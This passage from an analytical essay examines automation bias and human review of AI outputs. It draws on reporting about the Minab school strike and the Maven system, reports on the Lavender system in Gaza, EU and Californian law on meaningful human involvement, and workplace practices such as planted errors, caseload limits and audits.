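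The cuts had also stopped updates to the military's "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, a former official in the office responsible, told the Associated Press that people there knew the lists were out of date (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). Even a full team relying on those lists might therefore have missed the school. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets would also have had 100 each to review.

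On the morning of the strike, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. Missiles hit the compound at about 10:45, according to the provincial governor, while families were still arriving. Bloomberg's sources counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles at the school, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the compound.

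American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long reviewers spent on each target, because they had worked on the list for days and many people could review different targets at once.

The number of deaths is also uncertain. Airwars, a group in London that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and estimates a total of between 157 and 168. News reports attribute several higher figures to Iranian state media, including one of at least 175 dead and another of 168 children and 14 adults. Independent researchers could not visit the site, and Iran had shut down the internet.

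### Competing explanations

Bloomberg summarised the inquiry in an October article, which The Straits Times republished as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. According to the article, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. The Hindustan Times, which also summarised the September investigation, reported that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

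Former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed people instead. They said analysts had failed to notice the changes in the satellite images or to add public information about the school to the database. Software might have done better, since computer vision can compare old and new images in detail, and Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses. Reviewers could have asked for an image comparison, but an entry that matches an old image gives them little reason to suspect an error.

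These explanations are easier to reconcile than Albergotti's headline suggests. People let the record go out of date, and others may then have relied on Maven to detect that it was outdated. The former officials spoke six months before Bloomberg published what people involved in the inquiry had told it. They gave good reasons to doubt that an AI had mistaken a school for a base, but those reasons do not rule out that people trusted Maven too much.

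Palantir says that looking after the data in Maven and spotting faults in the intelligence are not its job, and that no evidence points to a failure of its software. The company has an interest in saying this, but nothing in the public accounts contradicts how it describes the division of work. After the strike, it built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These tools show that such checks were possible, but they don't show that Palantir had previously agreed to provide them.

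In Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings in important databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, an explanation that fits the claim about speed more closely. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings included repeated calls to verify the old intelligence again.

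If this is right, Minab is a better example of time pressure making a warning ineffective than the police or insurance cases. Unlike "AI can make mistakes", these warnings identified a specific weakness and called for a specific check. But if nearly every Iranian site had one, commanders could not have used them to decide which sites to check first.

The commanders in CNN's account knew that the intelligence was old and went ahead, so that decision, at least, did not show automation bias. Better training about the limits of AI would not have helped them much, but more analysts or a shorter target list might have. The staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence had a different problem. Both accounts could be true of different people in the same operation.

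### Relying on a check that does not exist

A reviewer who overlooks an outdated record because Maven has not flagged it makes an omission error, whether or not the system was supposed to flag it. The aid in the flight simulator was meant to announce every event and sometimes failed to. According to Palantir, Maven was not meant to find faults in the intelligence, so the absence of a flag was no evidence that the intelligence was sound.

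Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are misclassified. If a system flags nine of them, only one error is left among the unflagged targets, and a reviewer can reasonably spend little time looking for it. If the system does not check for such errors, all ten are left. A reviewer who wrongly believes that it does check will think the risk is about a tenth of its true level. In the inequality *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*, this reviewer underestimates *p*, the chance of an error, and may skip a check that they would otherwise have made even when short of time.

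A good disclaimer could prevent this kind of mistake. If reviewers read "Maven does not check whether the underlying intelligence is current", they would know that they still had to check this themselves. It is unclear whether anyone told the staff at Central Command this before the war. Palantir's new tools will create a different risk. Reviewers who know that the software now looks for inconsistencies will have more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment similarly spent less time on applications when they had a more accurate AI.

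Having many reviewers did not make up for the false assumption, because reviewers who rely on the same entry and the same old image are likely to miss the same errors. The reviewers at Minab had different professions, but a lawyer who asks whether a naval base is a lawful target will usually accept someone else's word that it is a naval base.

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 had independent evidence, but the observation never reached the people who developed targets. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in July what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens once they do. These questions bear on the claim that errors persist when staff have less chance to discuss the output. At Minab, however, the connection between the analyst and the target database was missing years before the war created time pressure.

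### The twenty-second reviews reported in Gaza

An earlier case involves much stronger allegations of rushed review. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

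The Israeli army denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions in international law and the army's own rules.

If the officers are right, the review could catch very few of the errors that mattered. Checking that the target is a man reveals a mistake if the system has marked a woman, but not if it has confused a militant with a relative, a police officer or a civilian of the same name. Extra seconds would not help unless the reviewer used them to look at other evidence. The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of the system's choices and found about 10 per cent wrong. Commanders who kept using the system after that knew it made errors and had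 decided to accept the harm that error rate implied.

The Minab accounts give no comparable figure for the time spent on each target. Lavender reportedly inferred which people were militants, while Maven worked with an existing classification of a building. In both cases, though, people could have followed a rule requiring human approval of each strike while doing almost no independent checking.

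### What the inquiry could show about tempo

Time pressure plausibly explains part of what happened at Minab, but it cannot explain all of it. The analyst's note was about seven years old, and earlier reviews had missed the false classification even when there was far less urgency. The short preparation for war then limited the last chance to find the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip the optional vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone at Central Command requested it.

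Some useful checks would have taken little time. Searching public sources for five minutes per target would take about 83 hours for 1,000 targets, which four people could do in two long days. Examining fresh satellite images takes longer. If it took two hours per target, a figure assumed here for illustration, the work would take 2,000 hours, which about 42 analysts could do in four twelve-hour days. The military did assign extra analysts to vet targets during the war, according to The Washington Post, so the time available for each target depended partly on staffing. These estimates rely on hindsight, because they assume that reviewers knew which sources to search and could recognise a school under its Persian name.

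A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the strike followed naturally from the cuts to civilian-harm staff and from Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. If so, the managers' priorities were a cause along with the deadline. However, the official spoke anonymously and gave no evidence that any reviewer had approved this target to please a superior. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Project Maven, put more weight on the neglect of targeting as a profession. He told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely find people for the work even in 2017.

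The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April 2026, and officials told Bloomberg in October that the report had been almost complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that it would be held until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike had still not been given. A separate UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, but this finding does not establish how much AI or time pressure contributed.

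The full report could show how long each reviewer spent on the target, what Maven displayed, and whether that included the image's age. It could also show how many targets carried warnings like those CNN described and what commanders did about the rest. Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, has said that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible". Without those details, nobody can judge whether that commander ignored an available check or would become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

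Even a complete account of one strike would not show how much a faster tempo raises the error rate. Investigators would need to re-examine a random sample of the other targets from the first day and compare it with a sample from a slower campaign. The sample would need to be random because some errors, such as a strike on an empty warehouse that had been wrongly classified, may never have come to anyone's attention.

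## Legal duties and working practices that make checking more likely

AI contracts usually make the customer responsible for checking output and let the customer decide how much time reviewers get. European law limits that freedom. A regulator can treat a decision as fully automated if the human review was a formality, and from December 2027 many organisations that deploy AI will have to give their reviewers training and support.

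### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but it must provide safeguards. These usually include the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the decision.

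Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that a decision falls outside Article 22 if a person reviews the output on its merits and can change it. An organisation cannot avoid the article by adding a reviewer who does almost nothing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes 2018 EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's result without any real influence on it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

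The worker in the benefits office has the authority, but two minutes per file is too little time to open the payslip. They therefore do not consider all the relevant data, and an applicant could argue that the refusal was automated. A European insurer whose doctors signed denials in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's did, would find it very hard to pass the test. However, the guidelines set no minimum time, and *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

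In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied scores to lenders, which then decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Legiscope's *GDPR Article 22 automated decision making* cautions that the ruling does not bring every score or every human-supported decision under the article.

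Britain has since added "meaningful human involvement" to its own version of the law. In *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment tools, the ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

California has the clearest American definition of human involvement, in regulations on automated decisions that the state approved in September 2025 under its consumer privacy act. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business whose reviewers do not meet this standard must follow the rules on automated decisions, which include telling people about the system beforehand and often letting them opt out. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to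 comply. The regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, but they apply only to businesses, so a public benefits office would be exempt.

The Californian test comes close to requiring a check, because the reviewer has to analyse other information as well as the output. But it too does not specify how long the analysis should take, and a regulator would have to work out from records or interviews whether the reviewer did it.

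### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions automation bias. It sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Military systems are exempt.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The vendor must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. This requirement is modest, since awareness has done little in experiments. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid was fallible, and the warning that Kupfer and colleagues tested led people to look at more evidence but did not improve their choices. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act does not adequately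 address design and context as causes of the bias because it concentrates on vendors.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The article does not mention time or caseloads, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but a court might decide that support includes enough time. Under the Act, a deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so poor review could be expensive even when no applicant appeals.

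The two articles together might still limit output targets. A vendor can identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must follow the vendor's instructions when using the system. If a vendor stated in the instructions that a proper review takes twelve minutes, an office with a two-minute target would struggle to show that it was following them. But vendors have little reason to write this, because they sell these systems partly on the time they save.

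Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately verify any match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer is likely to repeat it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. When police search recorded footage, Article 26 still forbids them to make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based on such a match alone.

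The main duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a benefits office with an older system could have more than three years left to comply.

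The same regulation weakened an existing duty. Vendors and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Whether people can do what the law asks

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence does not show people can do this reliably. If so, oversight rules protect the public less than they appear to, and they also do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can point to the human reviewer when critics object, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

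Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would instead require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve it.

The objection is weaker if poor oversight results from how organisations arrange the work rather than from a fixed human weakness, and much of the evidence suggests that it does. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, pay and feedback for accuracy roughly doubled the rate at which people overrode a faulty chatbot. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected far more plans than individual commands. A government could therefore keep the human reviewer and regulate the working conditions. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect errors after long exposure to a system, and whether their task is organised so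 that they can realistically scrutinise its output under time pressure.

Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, share much of Green's criticism. They write that rules on human involvement let vendors and deployers shirk responsibility. They propose a minimum standard of "verifiability", which depends on the system, the user and the context, and they expect the weakest of the three to limit verifiability overall. A payslip two clicks away makes a draft easy to verify, but only if the worker has time to open it. Under such a standard, an office could not use a better screen or another training course to make up for a caseload that leaves no time for checking.

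Green's test could also be too strict if officials applied it to the algorithm alone, because people make mistakes when they decide benefits cases by hand. The fair comparison is with the process the system would replace. Even so, an agency that doesn't know how many errors its reviewers catch has no good answer to Green, because it can't tell whether its safeguard works.

### Training with real errors

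Working practices can provide some of the conditions for checking that the law does not specify. Researchers have tested training and the timing of AI advice mainly in laboratories and simulated tasks. Real workplaces use planted errors, caseload limits and audits, but seldom with a comparison group. There seem to be no good direct tests of requiring written reasons for agreeing with the AI, or of warning managers.

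In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested training in which people experience the system's mistakes. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system using an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later looked up more of the information needed to verify its advice than the others did. They still did not check everything, and the experiment was too small to establish how far the training prevented commission errors.

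People probably learn more from encountering an error than from reading that errors happen. They see what an error looks like and where to find the evidence against it, which can raise both *p*, the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error, and *q*, the chance that a check finds the error. For example, a benefits office could train staff on twenty old drafts, four of which used income from the wrong year.

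The main difficulty is keeping the training examples up to date, because a model update may remove the mistakes that staff have learned to look for and introduce others. The effect of the training may also fade as staff see more correct drafts, and training doesn't give them more time to check.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who form their own view before seeing the AI's cannot anchor on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in 2021, along with other ways to make people think before accepting advice. In their study, 199 online participants answered questions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. In one design, people decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with immediately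 showing the suggestion and an explanation.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. An employer who lets staff choose their screen layout may therefore find that those who most need the delay turn it off.

In a later, less encouraging test, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer may have made them more attached to it.

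Recording an answer first did not make the radiologists take longer, but they had to read each image anyway. In the benefits office, the draft saves time because the worker does not assess the case from the beginning. Asking the worker for one important fact before showing the draft would take less time than asking for a full assessment. If it took a minute to find the applicant's income, doing so for 120 cases would take two hours of an eight-hour day. The software could then compare the worker's figure with the one in the draft and point out any difference, which would catch the error in the example without relying on the worker to notice it.

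### Planted errors

Airports use planted errors to keep baggage screeners alert. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. A message soon afterwards reveals that the threat was artificial, so screeners learn whether they found it. They also get regular practice at finding things that passengers rarely carry.

Laboratory research explains why this might help. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching for tools in images that resembled luggage X-rays missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Much of the improvement came from people being more willing to report a target, so false alarms also increased.

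An office could put one wrong draft a day into each reviewer's queue, which would be less than 1 per cent of the work for a reviewer who handles 120 cases a day. Over a year of 220 working days, this would show what share of such errors the reviewer catches, to within about six percentage points. Anthropic used a similar method when it put dangerous commands in front of its testers, and learned something it could not have learned from the 97 per cent approval rate.

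The office must make sure that no planted refusal reaches an applicant. It also has to copy the plausible mistakes that its system really makes, because reviewers will soon recognise crude ones. If managers use missed errors mainly to punish people, staff may warn one another about the planted errors, and detection rates will then partly reflect those warnings rather than careful checking. Airports have used planted images for many years, which shows that the practice is workable, but its effect on reviewers of AI drafts is still an inference.

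### Limits on cases per reviewer

American rules for medical laboratories are a precedent for limiting caseloads by law. In 1987 newspapers reported that overworked staff were missing cancers in cervical smear tests, and Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the following year. Under the resulting rules, nobody may examine more than 100 slides by eye in 24 hours, or examine that many in less than eight hours. At that limit, each slide gets an average of 4.8 minutes, slightly more than the benefits worker has for each file at 120 cases a day.

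To keep the maximum from becoming a norm, the rules also forbid laboratories to use the figure of 100 as a performance target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on that person's performance, and reassess it at least every six months. The laboratory must also have someone re-examine at least 10 per cent of the cases that screeners judged negative.

A workload limit directly affects the time available for checking, which training and warnings cannot change. The best evidence that checking time matters in a working organisation comes from Frakes and Wasserman's study of patent examiners, who granted more patents as their time allowance shrank. However, these examiners did not use AI. The smear-test rules show that a legal limit is workable, but their existence does not show how many errors they prevent.

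Halving each reviewer's caseload doubles the number of reviewers an office needs. Requiring extra signatures also takes up staff time, though less visibly. If senior engineers have to approve AI-assisted changes, as Amazon reportedly planned, they will have less time for other work, and they too may start to glance at the changes instead of checking them.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. They regard errors in the reported reviews of Lavender's targets in Gaza as wrongful use of the system, rather than automation bias, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets. An organisation that attributes such errors to its reviewers' psychology will probably train the reviewers when it should change their caseload.

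### Audits of review time and overrides

Systems that record when a reviewer opens and closes a file make it easy to detect reviews that were too short for the reviewer to have read the file. An auditor who found an average review time of 1.2 seconds could conclude without further evidence that nobody had read the files. The AI Act will help because it requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep those systems' logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them.

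Longer review times prove much less, because a reviewer who knows that the office measures them can leave a file open while doing something else. Override rates are just as easy to manipulate. Both figures are most useful for finding outliers, such as a reviewer who has rejected nothing for six months or a team whose review times halved after a new target.

Someone has to reread a random sample of decisions to learn whether they were right. In the worked example, a reviewer with 120 cases a day handles 2,400 in a month of twenty working days. Rereading 1 per cent of them, or 24 files, at twelve minutes each would take just under five hours. But this reviewer misses 2.7 errors in 120 cases, so the sample would contain only about half a missed error on average. An office would have to combine samples from a whole team, or from many months, to learn much. It can measure individual reviewers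 far more efficiently with planted errors, but random samples also reveal mistakes that nobody thought of planting.

Audits are common, but there is little evidence on whether they make reviewers check AI output more carefully. In Skitka's experiments, students who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors. An audit could have the same effect if reviewers believe someone will look at the evidence behind their decisions. An audit that only counts closed files would add to the pressure to meet the output target.

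### Written reasons and warnings to managers

Requiring reviewers to explain why they accept an AI recommendation, as well as why they reject one, stops them from avoiding the explanation by agreeing. Privacy International found that officials using the Home Office's immigration tool have to give an explanation only when they reject its recommendation. Writing reasons takes time, and reviewers may fill a free-text box with stock phrases. They can also ask an AI to write the reason, in which case the text is not evidence that anyone checked.

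A short factual question is harder to answer without looking up the answer. The form could ask for the applicant's income and the document where the worker found it. This holds reviewers to account for how they reached a decision. Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite a meta-analysis that found this kind of accountability works better for easy tasks, while accountability for results works better for difficult ones. Looking up an income is easy, but for a difficult task, such as judging whether a patient can manage at home, a required form may add paperwork without improving the decision.

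Jovchevski and colleagues propose more elaborate forms of "friction". One is a "reflection machine", a program that questions users about their reasons for a decision. Another presents "defeaters", considerations that count against the recommendation. Either could help a reviewer who has seen the contrary evidence and is about to follow the system anyway. But Hondrich and Ruschemeier also point to a research review in which the most effective measures against automation bias reduced mental effort, for example through simpler screens and fewer distractions. Because friction adds effort, it is best kept for doubtful or high-stakes cases.

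Warnings usually go to reviewers, who cannot change the target for how many cases they handle. A warning to the manager who sets the target could be much more specific. Before the manager approves a target of 120 cases a day, for example, it could show that full checks at twelve minutes each would take 24 hours, three times the length of an eight-hour shift. The manager could then lower the target, hire more staff, make checks quicker or openly accept the errors. Openly accepting them would leave a record, which might matter if an inquiry later had to decide whether to blame the reviewer or the person who set the pace.

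This is the only kind of warning that addresses the cause of the time shortage, but it works only if the manager wants to act. According to CNN's sources, commanders planning the strikes on Iran bypassed explicit warnings about old intelligence because they were in a hurry. A warning that managers can dismiss with one click might be no more effective than the line on the benefits worker's screen. Requiring managers to sign the calculation, or sending a copy to an auditor, would make the warning harder to ignore.

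### When more overriding makes decisions worse

All these practices could do harm if they lead people to reject good output. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) provides evidence of this from 15 companies that hired people for routine service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could overrule them.

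After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25 per cent longer. This mattered to the companies because half of the employees whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days, part of which they had spent in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each manager overruled the test. They counted every pair in which the manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, and divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager has chosen one yellow over two greens, which makes two pairs. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the manager's rate is one third. The average rate in the study was 22 per cent.

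Managers who overruled the test more often made hires who left sooner, which suggests that they were not overruling it only when they knew something the test did not capture. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a rate of overruling one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6 per cent shorter. Managers first passed over some applicants rated green but hired them later, and these applicants stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired before them. In a smaller group of companies that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that the managers' choices were more productive.

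The study was not an experiment, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues reduce this problem with several checks but cannot rule it out. They also caution that managers may have more useful knowledge when hiring for skilled jobs. The managers in this study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

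Experts can have similar trouble. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, each case should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both.

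Wrongly overturning even a small share of correct outputs can cancel the benefit of review. Suppose a system is wrong in 3 per cent of cases and a reviewer corrects half of these errors, which improves 1.5 per cent of all decisions. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns more than about 1.5 per cent of the correct outputs, the review increases the total number of errors. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a wrongly overturned output, the reviewer can overturn about 7.7 per cent of correct outputs before the harm exceeds the benefit.

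This is a good reason to prefer practices that bring new evidence into the decision, such as finding the income on the payslip, to those that only make people more suspicious. It is a weak reason to stop checking, because the hiring managers were judging a test's results by their own impressions, which predicted less well than the test, whereas a reviewer who compares a draft with a reliable document will seldom reject a correct draft.

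People also fail to correct errors when the evidence is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work that had received 5 out of 10. Each answer was labelled as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could see the fair mark. For some teachers it was 8, which made the 5 too harsh, and for others it was 2, which made the 5 too generous. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI had.

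When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were still 1.39 points from the fair one on average if they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, district and background, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

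The students in the example lost marks because teachers overrode the AI too little. The teachers had no deadline and their check was unusually easy, but each judged only one exercise and no real student's grade depended on it. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers saw strictness as a sign of competence. If benefits workers do the same, they will be slower to correct a wrong refusal than a wrong award, and an audit that combines both in a single override rate would hide the difference.
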